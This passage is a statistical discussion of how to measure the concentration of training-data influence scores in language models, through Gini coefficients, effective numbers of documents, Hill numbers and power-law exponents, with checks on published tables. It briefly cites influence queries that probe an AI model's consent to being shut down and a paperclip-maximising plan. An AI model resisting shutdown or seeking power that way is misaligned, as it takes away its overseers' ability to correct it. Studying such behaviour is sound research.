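| Tulu | 36,014 | 0.7825 | 0.6005 | 0.7977 |
| SafeRLHF | 80,672 | 0.1184 | 0.6798 | 0.1796 |

Most scores are exactly zero because the fitting procedure includes an l1 penalty, a term that grows with the sum of the scores' absolute values.

Dagli and colleagues interpret the lower sparsity in fine-tuning as a sign that these datasets have a broader influence on individual predictions. The counts of non-zero scores are consistent with this, as they are hundreds of times higher than in pretraining. The Gini coefficients of 0.78 to 0.89 for FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu are less informative than they seem, because the zeros alone account for 0.60 to 0.68.

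The Gini coefficient of the non-zero scores is about 0.39 for FLAN, 0.46 for Tulu and 0.66 for Alpaca. Tulu's non-zero scores are more unequal than FLAN's, but FLAN has a slightly higher overall coefficient because a larger fraction of its scores are zero.

These three figures are rough because they assume that the columns are averages over the same queries, and even then they give more weight to queries with many non-zero scores. The top-10-per-cent column suggests higher values for two of the datasets. In FLAN, the top 10 per cent of all examples make up 30 per cent of those with non-zero scores and hold 82 per cent of the influence. If every query had the same profile, the coefficient would have to be at least 0.52. The corresponding minimum for Tulu is 0.55. Either the queries differ considerably or the columns do not fully match.

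### Rows that conflict with the zero-fraction bound

No single list of scores could produce the SafeRLHF row. If a fraction 0.68 of the scores are zero, the Gini coefficient must be at least 0.68, but the table lists 0.118. Only 32 per cent of the examples have non-zero scores, so the top 10 per cent of all examples must hold at least 0.10/0.32, or 31 per cent, of the influence, but the table lists 18 per cent. Both limits also apply to averages over queries, provided that every query has at least one non-zero score.

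Queries whose scores are all zero could explain part of the gap. The Gini formula gives 0/0 for such a query, and a program may record the coefficient as 0 and the fraction of zeros as 1. The average coefficient can then fall below the average fraction of zeros.

This cannot be the whole explanation for SafeRLHF. The median query has 80,672 non-zero scores, so at most half the queries can have none. Even if exactly half had none, the average coefficient would be at least 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, which is still above 0.118. There are probably far fewer such queries, because the median count is 32.0 per cent of the 251,963 examples and the table's fraction of zeros implies the same percentage. Many all-zero queries would have made the two percentages differ.

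The SafeRLHF figures would be possible if they described only the non-zero scores. The coefficient for all examples would then be 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.118, or about 0.72, close to the values for the other fine-tuning datasets. This is only a guess, and it does not explain the pretraining rows, where a list of 54 scores cannot have a coefficient above 1 − 1/54 = 0.981.

The pretraining coefficients also fall below the bound, by a smaller margin. A fraction of zeros that rounds to 1.0000 is at least 0.99995, so the coefficient must be at least 0.99995 too, but the smallest model's coefficient is 0.9883. To explain this gap, all-zero queries would have to make up about 1.2 per cent of the 500 queries, or roughly six.

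The four coefficients fall short of 1 by amounts almost inversely proportional to the size of the models' training sets, which all-zero queries do not obviously explain. The shortfalls are 0.0117, 0.0054, 0.0031 and 0.0018, for training sets of 2.7, 5.8, 10.9 and 18.2 billion tokens. The formula 1 − m/n produces this pattern when the number of contributors m stays constant. However, the smallest training set had more than a million examples, so m would have to be above 10,000, far more than the median of 54 non-zero scores.

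All of this comes from arithmetic on the printed table, so the cause could be anything from a rounding step in the code to mixed-up columns. As of October 2026, the paper does not appear to have a later version, and the project website of Dagli and colleagues has no revised table. Until the table is corrected, the counts of non-zero scores are a better guide to their pretraining results than the Gini coefficients, and the SafeRLHF coefficient is best left out of comparisons.

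### Why samples understate the coefficient

Like a top share, the Gini coefficient of a sample tends to be too low when the scores have a very heavy tail. Researchers who score every example in a fine-tuning set avoid this error.

Fontanari and colleagues measured the bias in simulations with a power law that holds over the whole range of values. If its tail exponent is ζ, and ζ is greater than 1, the true coefficient is

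$$G=\frac{1}{2\zeta-1}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0.5 for an exponent of 1.5 and 0.833 for an exponent of 1.1, which Taleb and Douady used in their simulations of the top share. Fontanari and colleagues averaged the coefficient over 100 million simulated samples of each size.

| Sample size | Mean sample Gini | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 0.122 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 0.058 |
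| 1 million | 0.790 | 0.043 |
| 10 million | 0.802 | 0.031 |
| True value | 0.833 | |

The Gini coefficient has a smaller error than the share of the top 1 per cent. With a thousand draws, the Gini coefficient is 15 per cent too low and the top share is 38 per cent too low. With 10 million draws, the errors are 4 and 10 per cent respectively.

The bias arises when the scores have infinite variance, which happens when the exponent is between 1 and 2. Fontanari and colleagues prove that the error of the sample coefficient then follows a distribution with a long right tail instead of a symmetric bell curve, even in very large samples. As a result, most samples give too low a coefficient.

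Larger samples help only slowly. The spread of the estimates shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-(\zeta-1)/\zeta},$$

apart from a factor that changes very slowly with n. If the variance is finite, the spread shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as much data halves it. At an exponent of 1.5, halving it takes eight times as much data, and at 1.1 about two thousand times as much.

Fontanari and colleagues recommend fitting the exponent by maximum likelihood (choosing the value that makes the observed scores most probable) and putting it into the formula for the true coefficient. In their simulations, this estimate had no measurable bias at any sample size. At an exponent of 1.2, a direct calculation needed at least 80 million observations to come within 0.02 of the true coefficient as often as the fitted estimate did with 100.

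That comparison favours the fitted estimate because the simulated data came from exactly the distribution it assumes. Grosse and colleagues fitted their exponent only to the top 500 sequences, so it gives the Gini coefficient among those sequences but no information about the millions below them.

Fontanari and colleagues propose a correction for cases where a full model is not available. It adds to the sample coefficient the distance between the mean and the peak of the lopsided error distribution. In simulated samples of 10 to 2,000 values, the corrected coefficient was always closer to the true value, markedly so up to about 1,000 values. They advise caution because the correction requires an estimate of the tail exponent, and often of the mean as well. The correction also shrinks as the sample grows, which limits its usefulness for scans of millions of documents.

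Zero scores can make the bias look small. Suppose 99 per cent of the documents in a corpus have a score of zero and the rest follow the power law with an exponent of 1.1. The true coefficient is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.833 = 0.9983. A sample with a thousand non-zero scores would give about 0.9971 on average, an error of only 0.0012. But when the coefficient is this close to 1, its distance from 1 is the informative part, and that would be 0.0029 instead of 0.0017, or about 70 per cent too large.

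## The effective number of contributing documents

The effective number of contributing documents is the number of equally influential documents that would give the same concentration as the actual distribution of influence. It is 50 for fifty equal contributors and 5,000 for five thousand, whatever the size of the corpus. In a corpus of 5 million documents, the Gini coefficient barely changes between these two cases. The main weakness of the effective number is that one very influential document can make it small even when millions of other documents hold most of the influence.

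### The sum of squared shares

The usual calculation starts by squaring every document's share and adding up the squares. The sum goes by the name of inverse participation ratio, a term from physics. If m documents contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, each contributor has a share of 1/m, so

$$\sum_i p_i^2=m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}=\frac{1}{m}.$$

The reciprocal is m, the number of contributors. For unequal shares, the same reciprocal defines the effective number of order 2:

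$$D_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

In the ten-document example, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and so on down to 0.0004, and they add up to 0.2258. The effective number is 1/0.2258 = 4.43.

The sum of squared shares is also the probability that two independent random draws pick the same document, when each document's chance of being drawn equals its share of the influence. In the example, this probability is 22.6 per cent, the same as it would be for a hypothetical 4.43 documents with equal shares.

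Unlike the Gini coefficient, the effective number stays the same when 90 documents with a score of zero are added to the example, but repeating each of the ten scores ten times raises it to 44.3. It therefore fails one of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria, which requires a measure of sparsity to ignore such repetition. In ecology, where the effective number counts species, Jost's *Entropy and diversity* (2006) instead requires diversity to double when every species splits into two equal groups. Both requirements are reasonable. A measure that doubles suits an analyst who wants to know how many documents matter, while one that ignores repetition is needed to show how unequal the scores are.

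The effective number can also be written in terms of the spread of the scores. If N is the number of documents and c is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the mean, then

$$D_2=\frac{N}{1+c^2}.$$

A random tenth of a corpus therefore has roughly a tenth of the effective number, as long as c is stable across samples. With very heavy tails, c is not stable, and how the effective number grows with scan size depends on the tail exponent. In either case, an effective number from a scan means little without the scan size.

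### Hill numbers and the choice of order

Squaring is only one way to weight the shares. Jost derives the general version by raising each share to a power q and looking for the number D of equal documents that would have the same sum. Since D equal shares of 1/D give D × (1/D)^q, or D^(1−q), the answer is

$$D_q=\left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

These are the Hill numbers, and q is their order. At q = 0 every non-zero share counts as 1, so D₀ is the number of documents with any influence. At q = 2, D₂ is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares.

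At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, but the formula has a limit. The logarithm of D_q is the logarithm of the sum divided by 1 − q, and both parts go to zero as q approaches 1. The ratio of their derivatives is the Shannon entropy of the shares, so

$$D_1=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right).$$

As q goes to infinity, the largest share dominates the sum and the limit is

$$D_\infty=\frac{1}{\max_i p_i}.$$

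In the ten-document example, D₀ is 10, D₁ is 6.23, D₂ is 4.43 and D∞ is 2.5.

The effective number always falls or stays level as q rises. *Measuring diversity*, by Leinster and Cobbold, explains why. If we draw a document with probability equal to its share, the effective number is the reciprocal of the drawn document's average share. The order q determines the kind of average: harmonic at q = 0, geometric at q = 1, arithmetic at q = 2 and the maximum at infinity. Each of these is at least as large as the one before, so the effective number cannot rise. If all the contributors have equal shares, every average is the same and the effective number does not depend on q.

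A plot of D_q against q is a diversity profile. Leinster and Cobbold found that profiles in ecology tend to drop sharply between q = 0 and q = 1 and level off soon after q = 2, so the values at 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually describe the shape well. They also proved that two lists with the same complete profile contain the same shares. The profile therefore contains as much information as the Lorenz curve together with the number of documents.

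The second list from the section on top shares (30, 28, 27, 3 and six scores of 2) has a profile that crosses the first:

| Order | Original list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 3.82 |
| Infinity | 2.50 | 3.33 |

The second list is more concentrated at orders 1 and 2 but less concentrated from order 3 upwards, where its three largest shares, which are nearly equal, count for more than the small remaining ones. Such crossings are common. In data on seabed animals at 16 Norwegian sites, Leinster and Cobbold counted at least 53 crossings among the 120 pairs of sites.

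For influence scores, the differences between orders can be very large. Suppose one document holds 10 per cent of the influence and 5 million others share the remaining 90 per cent equally. The squared share of the top document is 0.01, and the squares of all the others add up to less than 0.0000002, so D₂ is almost exactly 100. The top hundred documents hold only slightly more than 10 per cent of the influence, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from D₂ that about a hundred documents explain the behaviour. For the same scores, D₁ is about 1.5 million and D∞ is 10. Reporting D₁ beside D₂ is enough to reveal such a case.

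### Species, firms, parties and wave functions

Researchers in several fields arrived at the same formula. In ecology, Hill's *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) related the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index to a single generalised entropy. He presented them as points on a continuum of measures that estimate the effective number of species and differ only in how much weight they give to rarer species.

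Jost argued three decades later that ecologists should convert their indices to effective numbers before interpreting them. One of his examples is a community with 100 species, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.967. These figures are hard to compare, but as effective numbers they are 100, 50 and 30, which shows that a few species dominate. In another example, a seemingly small fall in entropy from 4.5 to 4.1 after a treatment corresponds to a fall from 90 to 60 effective species. The Gini–Simpson index is 1 minus the sum of squared shares. It is unrelated to the Gini coefficient of the previous section, though both are named after Corrado Gini.

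Economists apply the sum of squares to market shares and call it the Herfindahl or Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Its reciprocal is the "numbers equivalent", the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index. Some competition authorities enter the shares as percentages, which multiplies the index by 10,000. On that scale, the ten documents would have an index of 2,258.

In political science, Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *“Effective” Number of Parties*, needed a count that reflected parties' relative sizes to study whether having many parties makes a political system unstable. Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, gives their formula in two versions, one using vote shares and one using seat shares, so the same election can have two effective numbers. A list of influence scores can too, when analysts choose different totals. Trinity College Dublin explains on its page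 about the measure that a value of 4.14 means a system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 equal parties, and warns against using the value as a proxy for the actual number of parties. The weighting has been disputed here as well. According to the Wikipedia article *Effective number of parties*, Juan Molinar proposed an index that gives special weight to the largest party, and John Wildgen proposed one that gives special weight to small parties.

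Physicists use the formula to describe how many sites a particle's wave function occupies. The state has an amplitude ψᵢ at each site, and the squares |ψᵢ|² are the probabilities of finding the particle there. These probabilities are the shares, so the inverse participation ratio is

$$\sum_i |\psi_i|^4\quad\text{when}\quad\sum_i|\psi_i|^2=1.$$

Some authors use "inverse participation ratio" for the sum of squared shares and others use it for the reciprocal, which can cause errors when someone borrows a formula or a piece of software. Since the sum is never above 1 and the effective number is never below 1, the printed value usually shows which one it is.

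The second difference is the squaring of amplitudes. If an analyst passes influence scores to a routine that expects amplitudes, the routine squares them before forming shares. It then returns

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4},$$

which is 1.86 for the ten documents instead of 4.43. Nothing about 1.86 looks wrong, so the mistake is easy to miss. Hurley and Rickard list the reciprocal of this expression among their fifteen measures, under the name of kurtosis. For a wave function the squares are the right choice because the probabilities add up to 1. For influence functions, the scores themselves are what add up to the estimated effect of a group, so the shares should come from the unsquared scores.

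Machine learning researchers also apply the participation ratio to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix to measure how many directions the data effectively vary in. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a paper on whether language models produce overly similar text, uses it this way and credits the formula to Bell and Dean in 1970. The eigenvalues are already variances, so the paper does not square them before forming shares. It also calculates effective rank, an entropy-based measure that differs from the participation ratio as order 1 differs from order 2. The paper notes that the two measures often agree qualitatively but can differ in size when the eigenvalues have a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail.

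### The ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm

Papers on sparsity often report the effective number in disguise. The L1 norm of a list is the sum of its absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squares. For non-negative scores,

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert_2}{\lVert s\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}{\sum_i s_i}=\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D_2}}.$$

Squaring any published ratio and taking the reciprocal gives the effective number. In the ten-document example, the ratio is 47.5/100 = 0.475, and 1/0.475² is again 4.43. If some scores are negative, this conversion uses shares of the gross total.

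Grosse and colleagues used the ratio to screen individual training sequences. After breaking down influence by token, they noticed that sequences whose influence came from very few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query. They marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio of norms over its tokens was above 2/3, which corresponds to an effective number below (3/2)² = 2.25 tokens. A 512-token sequence with equal influence from every token would have a ratio of 0.044, so a sequence can be much more concentrated than that and still pass.

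Grosse and colleagues present the threshold as a heuristic and leave open whether the flagged sequences reflect an error in the algorithm or a real pattern of influence. Unless they state otherwise, the top sequence they show for a query is the highest-scoring one below the threshold. Anyone calculating concentration across documents has to decide whether to keep the flagged sequences. They can have high scores, so excluding them may noticeably lower the largest shares.

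A related measure, due to Hoyer, rescales the ratio to run from 0 for equal scores to 1 for a single non-zero score. In Hurley and Rickard's definition it is equivalent to

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}-\sqrt{D_2}}{\sqrt{N}-1}.$$

The rescaling makes the statistic depend on irrelevant documents again. Its value for the ten documents is 0.49, and adding 90 documents with zero influence raises it to 0.88, although the effective number stays at 4.43.

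### Near-duplicates

The basic formula treats any two documents as completely different, so duplicates can inflate the effective number. An effective number of 1,000 is not very informative if the thousand documents are copies of one press release. Suppose the top document in the example, with a score of 40, is actually four copies of the same page with scores of 10 each. Listing them separately raises the effective number from 4.43 to 9.45.

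Leinster and Cobbold developed a version for ecology that takes similarity into account. It needs a number Zᵢⱼ for each pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. At order 2 the effective number becomes

$$D_2^Z=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j}p_i Z_{ij}p_j}.$$

The denominator is the average similarity of two documents drawn with probabilities equal to their shares. If Z is 1 for a document paired with itself and 0 for every other pair, it reduces to the sum of squared shares. For a general order other than 1 and infinity, the formula is

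$$D_q^Z=\left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)},\qquad (Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}p_j,$$

where (Zp)ᵢ is the total share of documents similar to document i, including itself.

Merging two identical items leaves this number unchanged, and treating nearly identical items as separate changes it only slightly. In the example, the effective number is 4.43 if the four copies have a similarity of 1, the same as if they were one document, and 4.68 if their similarity is 0.9. Leinster and Cobbold give a similar example of a community with three species, which make up 10, 30 and 60 per cent of it. If taxonomists split the largest species into two equal ones, the ordinary effective number of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. An effective number that accounts for a similarity of 0.9 between the two new species rises only to 1.75.

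Accounting for similarity can also change which of two lists is more concentrated. In one set of butterfly data, Leinster and Cobbold found the forest canopy at least as diverse as the understorey at every order when they ignored similarity. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the understorey was more diverse at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to one genus. Likewise, a query whose influence comes from many reposts of one article could seem less concentrated than another query when similarity is ignored, but more concentrated when it is included.

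The analyst chooses how to measure similarity. Leinster and Cobbold accept this and regard diversity as dependent on which characteristics matter. An auditor who wants to know how many independent authors a model learned something from could set Z to 1 for pairs of documents by the same author. An auditor looking for redundant training data would more naturally use overlap in wording or similarity between the documents' gradients.

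Large corpora raise two practical problems. The first is size, since a full table of similarities for 5 million documents has 25 trillion entries. At order 2, the analyst can avoid building the table by drawing random pairs of documents according to their shares and averaging their similarities. If the effective number is near 100,000, though, the average similarity is only about 0.00001, so the estimate would require millions of pairs. The second problem is background similarity, which limits the effective number however diverse the documents are. If every pair has a similarity of at least 0.05, the average is also at least 0.05, and the effective number can't exceed 20. Cosine similarities between text embeddings can easily have such a floor. Leinster and Cobbold mention several options, including setting similarities to zero beyond a chosen distance, which removes the floor.

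The correction applies only to the count. Summed scores can still over-count near-duplicates, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also notes. If the scores of the four copies overstate their joint contribution, their combined share of 40 per cent is too high, and no choice of Z will lower it.

### Order 0 and the published figures

The simplest effective number, the count of documents with a non-zero score, is also the least reliable. An influence function gives nearly every document some small score, even if only from numerical noise, so D₀ is close to the number of documents in the scan. Hurley and Rickard call the count of non-zero values completely inappropriate when there is noise. Counting only scores that reach a threshold makes the result depend on the threshold chosen. In the ten-document example, six documents score at least 5 and three score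 at least 10.

Even when non-contributing documents have exactly zero influence, a count of contributors estimated from a sample can be unreliable. Suppose that 50 documents in a corpus of 5 million have influence, and that a team scores a random 1 per cent of the corpus. The sample will contain 0.5 contributors on average. About 60 per cent of such samples will contain none, and scaling up from one or two would give an estimate of 100 or 200. With 5,000 contributors, the sample would contain about 50, and the estimate would typically be within about 15 per cent of the true count. The method therefore fails when influence is most concentrated, as do sample estimates of the higher-order effective numbers.

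Ecologists have a different problem with order 0, because they sample individual animals or plants and so see common species first and may never see the rarest. Hill therefore distinguished the diversity of a community from that of a sample, and Leinster and Cobbold assume a complete census throughout. By contrast, a random scan of training documents picks them regardless of influence, so it misses high-scoring and low-scoring documents at the same rate.

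As of October 2026, no study of training data attribution appears to have published an effective number of documents of order 1 or higher. The closest figures are the counts of non-zero scores from Dagli and colleagues, which are order-0 numbers and would generally be smaller under a stronger l1 penalty. They include the count among their checks on the quality of the fit and use other statistics to describe the distribution of influence.

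The effective number of order 2, D₂, cannot exceed the count, D₀, so it lies between 1 and 54 for a pretraining query with a typical count of 54. The published figures for fine-tuning on FLAN give a tighter upper limit. The median count of about 33,000 and the fraction of zeros imply roughly 98,000 training examples, and the top 10 per cent of these account for 82 per cent of the absolute influence. If a typical query matches these figures, D₂ is at most about 14,500, less than half the count.

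A top share limits D₂ in the same way for other studies. If a fraction f of N documents holds a share M of the influence, the sum of squares is smallest when scores are equal within the top group and equal within the rest, so

$$D_2\le\frac{N}{M^2/f+(1-M)^2/(1-f)}.$$

For the queries of Grosse and colleagues, the top 1 per cent of sequences held between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence. If the scan covered 5 million sequences, the upper limit on D₂ is about 2.25 million at a 12 per cent share and about 183,000 at 52 per cent. The actual values could be far lower, because a few very high scores within the top 1 per cent would reduce D₂ drastically. Researchers who have the scores can calculate D₂ exactly in one pass by keeping running totals of the scores and their squares.

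### Several queries for one behaviour

A behaviour such as flattery shows up in many answers, so researchers often probe it with a set of queries. Kowal and colleagues describe attributing the sum of the model's losses over a test set. Because influence is linear in the quantity being attributed, a document's score for the whole set is the sum of its scores for the individual queries. The analyst can calculate an effective number from these pooled scores or for each query separately, and comparing the two shows whether the queries depend on the same documents.

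Jost worked out this comparison for ecological communities. Gamma diversity is the effective number after pooling, and alpha diversity is the effective number for a typical community. Their ratio, beta diversity, is the effective number of distinct communities. For K equally weighted queries, beta diversity ranges from 1, if all the queries have identical shares, to K, if they have no documents in common.

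The alpha value is not the plain average of the effective numbers. At order 2, with equal weights, the analyst averages the sums of squares first and then takes the reciprocal:

$$D_2^{\alpha}=\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_i p_{ik}^2\right)^{-1},$$

where p_ik is document i's share of query k. The table compares the two methods for pairs of queries in which the contributing documents have equal shares.

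| First query | Second query | Plain average | Alpha | Pooled | Pooled / alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 documents | The same 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 documents | 50 others | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 document | 100 others | 50.5 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 2 |

In the last row, the plain average is far above the pooled value, which would suggest that the two queries together have fewer sources than a single query has on average. Critics had used this possibility as an argument against Hill numbers. Jost replied that averaging Hill numbers directly has no theoretical justification, and that the conversion to an effective number should come last. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* averages participation ratios directly to get its alpha value. The result legitimately describes the average group, but dividing the pooled ratio by it would not give the number of distinct groups.

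The alpha value of 1.98 is low because the one-document query dominates the average of the squares. At order 1, alpha is the geometric mean of the individual effective numbers, which is 10 for this pair. The pooled value is 20, so the ratio is again 2. Order 1 is therefore the better choice when queries differ greatly in concentration and the analyst wants a typical value as well as the ratio.

Summing raw scores gives more weight to queries with larger total influence, which may be larger only because the completion is longer. Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, shows that when communities share no species, the pooled sum of squares is the sum of each community's sum of squares multiplied by its squared weight. If the hundred-document query in the last row has ten times the total influence of the other, the weights are 10/11 and 1/11. The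 pooled sum of squares is then 2/121, and the pooled effective number rises from 3.96 to 60.5 without any change in the shares within either query.

Dividing each query's scores by their total before pooling restores equal weights. An analyst who wants to keep unequal weights can use order 1, where pooled diversity equals alpha times beta for any weights. At order 2, alpha had several competing definitions for unequal weights, and in 2006 Jost advised against using order 2 in that case. Leinster and Cobbold credit his 2007 paper with showing that only one definition keeps alpha and beta independent, but software may still use another.

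## The exponent of a fitted power law

Top shares, the Gini coefficient and the effective number describe documents that have already been scored. A fitted power law also predicts what a larger scan would find, because its single exponent measures how quickly documents become rarer as the score rises. Papers define that exponent in two ways, and the two values differ by exactly 1. For one published fit, the implied share of the top 1 per cent is either 9 or 66 per cent, depending on which definition the reported exponent follows.

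### Two exponents for the same tail

Suppose 400 documents score 0.01 or more, 100 score 0.02 or more, and 25 score 0.04 or more. Each doubling of the score divides the count by four. In a power law this factor is the same wherever the doubling starts. Few real quantities behave this way over their whole range, so analysts usually fit only the scores at or above a cutoff, x_min. These scores form the tail, and their survival function is

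$$P(x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\zeta}.$$

The tail exponent ζ is 2 in this example, since 2² = 4. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, with more documents at very high scores.

The probability density, which a histogram approximates, is the rate at which the survival function falls. Differentiating lowers the power by one more:

$$p(x)=\frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\zeta+1.$$

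Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) use α for the density exponent throughout *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*. Writers on wealth often use the same letter for the tail exponent, as in *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) and *Gini-stable Lorenz curves and their relation to the generalised Pareto distribution* (2023), so "α = 2.1" is ambiguous on its own.

There is a third convention. Ruis and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ranking of their top 500 documents, with both axes logarithmic. The document at rank r out of n has a fraction r/n of all documents at or above its score, so a power law gives

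$$s_{(r)}\propto r^{-1/\zeta}.$$

| Tail exponent ζ | Density exponent α | Slope of log score against log rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 | −0.91 |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | −0.48 |

A steeper line indicates a heavier tail in a ranking plot but a lighter tail in a plot of the survival function.

The exponent also determines which moments of the fitted distribution are finite. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, shows that the nth moment, the average of the nth power of the scores, is finite only if n is less than α − 1, which is ζ. The mean is therefore finite only if the tail exponent ζ is above 1, and the variance only if ζ is above 2. Any actual list of scores has a finite variance, but if the fitted distribution has an infinite one, the sample variance tends to keep growing as the scan grows and differs greatly from one scan to another.

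### Estimating the exponent

Maximum likelihood gives a short formula. For n scores at or above the cutoff, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

$$\ell(\zeta)=n\ln\zeta-n\ln x_{\min}-(\zeta+1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\min}}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to ζ to zero gives

$$\hat\zeta=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(x_i/x_{\min})},\qquad \hat\alpha=1+\hat\zeta.$$

The estimate is the reciprocal of the average log ratio between a score and the cutoff. Clauset and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to the Hill estimator of 1975, which is named after a different Hill from the Hill numbers. From the curvature of ℓ at its peak, the standard error is about

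$$\sigma=\frac{\hat\alpha-1}{\sqrt n}=\frac{\hat\zeta}{\sqrt n}.$$

Only the scores in the tail count towards n. A scan of 5 million documents with 500 above the cutoff has n = 500.

In the ten-document example, a cutoff of 5 leaves the scores 40, 20, 10, 8, 6 and 5. Their ratios to the cutoff are 8, 4, 2, 1.6, 1.2 and 1, and the logarithms add up to 4.81. The tail exponent is 6/4.81 = 1.25, with a standard error of 0.51. Other cutoffs give other answers:

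| Cutoff | Scores in the tail | ζ | α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

With so few scores, the fit can't show whether the mean is finite. Placing the cutoff at the lowest score in the tail, as here, also biases the estimate upwards. If the scores follow a power law, the estimate is on average 50 per cent too high with six scores and 0.4 per cent too high with 500.

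The lists of top documents that papers print are too short to estimate the exponent precisely, for the same reason. Grosse and colleagues list the six highest scores from their 52-billion-parameter model for each of several queries. For a question about a bullet fired into the sky, the scores run from 0.061 to 0.045, which gives a tail exponent of 9.2 with a standard error of 3.8. For the inflation query, they run from 0.055 to 0.021, which gives an exponent of 4.0 with a standard error of 1.6.

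Fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot is an older and less reliable method. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. Least-squares lines through two kinds of histogram gave 1.39 and 1.19. A line through the ranked data gave 2.487, which is much closer but still off by about forty times its nominal error of 0.0003. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50 with an error of 0.02. Rank slopes like those of Ruis and colleagues may therefore be close to the right value, but the usual regression errors greatly overstate their precision.

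Newman notes that the maximum-likelihood error covers only sampling error. It doesn't include uncertainty about the cutoff or the possibility that the data don't follow a power law, which needs a separate test. It also assumes that scores are independent, and near-duplicates in training data violate that assumption. If every sequence in a tail of 500 occurred in four nearly identical copies, the tail would hold only about 125 independent values, and the true error would be twice the calculated one.

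### The published exponents

Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws to the top 0.01 per cent of 5 million sequences, or 500 sequences per query. They give exponents for three of the eight queries they plotted. In one, the user tells an AI assistant that it now has ten times as many parameters and asks for a plan to produce paperclips. In another, the user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The third is called "water". Grosse and colleagues report no standard errors, but the formula gives them for either meaning of α.

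| Query | Printed α | Standard error if α is the density exponent | Standard error if α is the tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Water | 2.57 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The August 2023 text supports both meanings. It prints the cumulative distribution function above the cutoff as

$$1-\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

so the survival function falls with the power α, and α is the tail exponent. The same passage says that the nth moment is infinite when α is less than n + 1. That is the rule for the density exponent. For a tail exponent, the limit would be n.

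Grosse and colleagues conclude that the standard deviation is infinite for all three queries. This follows only if α is the density exponent. The tail exponents are then 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57, and even the highest is about six standard errors below 2, the threshold for a finite standard deviation. If the printed function is right instead, the tail exponents are 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57, and the fitted distributions have finite standard deviations, although 2.1 is only about one standard error above the threshold.

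α more likely means the density exponent. The rule for moments supports this reading, and so does the text's requirement that α be greater than 1, which is the condition for a density to have a finite total. A tail exponent only has to be greater than 0. Grosse and colleagues also follow the testing procedure of Clauset and colleagues, whose α is the density exponent. So the error is probably in the printed function.

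Readers can check which meaning applies from the paper's survival plot, because the two would produce very different lines. For the paperclips query, a tenfold increase in score should reduce the fraction of sequences scoring at least that high by a factor of about 13 if the tail exponent is 1.1, and by a factor of about 126 if it is 2.1. The plot should also be wider in the first case, where the highest of 500 scores is typically around 280 times the cutoff, compared with around 19 times in the second.

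The earlier warnings that samples understate top shares and Gini coefficients apply fully to the three queries if α is the density exponent, but the bias is much weaker if α is the tail exponent.

### From the exponent to the top share and the Gini coefficient

If a power law holds for every document and not only for the tail, its exponent fixes the whole Lorenz curve. The scores above any value x then average ζ/(ζ − 1) times x, provided that ζ is greater than 1. For all documents together, the average is ζ/(ζ − 1) times x_min. The top fraction p consists of the scores above

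$$x=x_{\min}\,p^{-1/\zeta},$$

so its average is p to the power −1/ζ times the overall average. Multiplying by the fraction of documents gives its share of the total:

$$M_p=p^{\,1-1/\zeta}.$$

Newman derives the same formula in terms of α and applies it to the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003, for which he estimated a density exponent of 2.09. With an exponent of 2.1, the richest 20 per cent would hold about 86 per cent of the wealth.

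The corresponding Lorenz curve is

$$L(u)=1-(1-u)^{1-1/\zeta}.$$

The area under this curve is (ζ − 1)/(2ζ − 1), which leads to the Gini formula given earlier, G = 1/(2ζ − 1).

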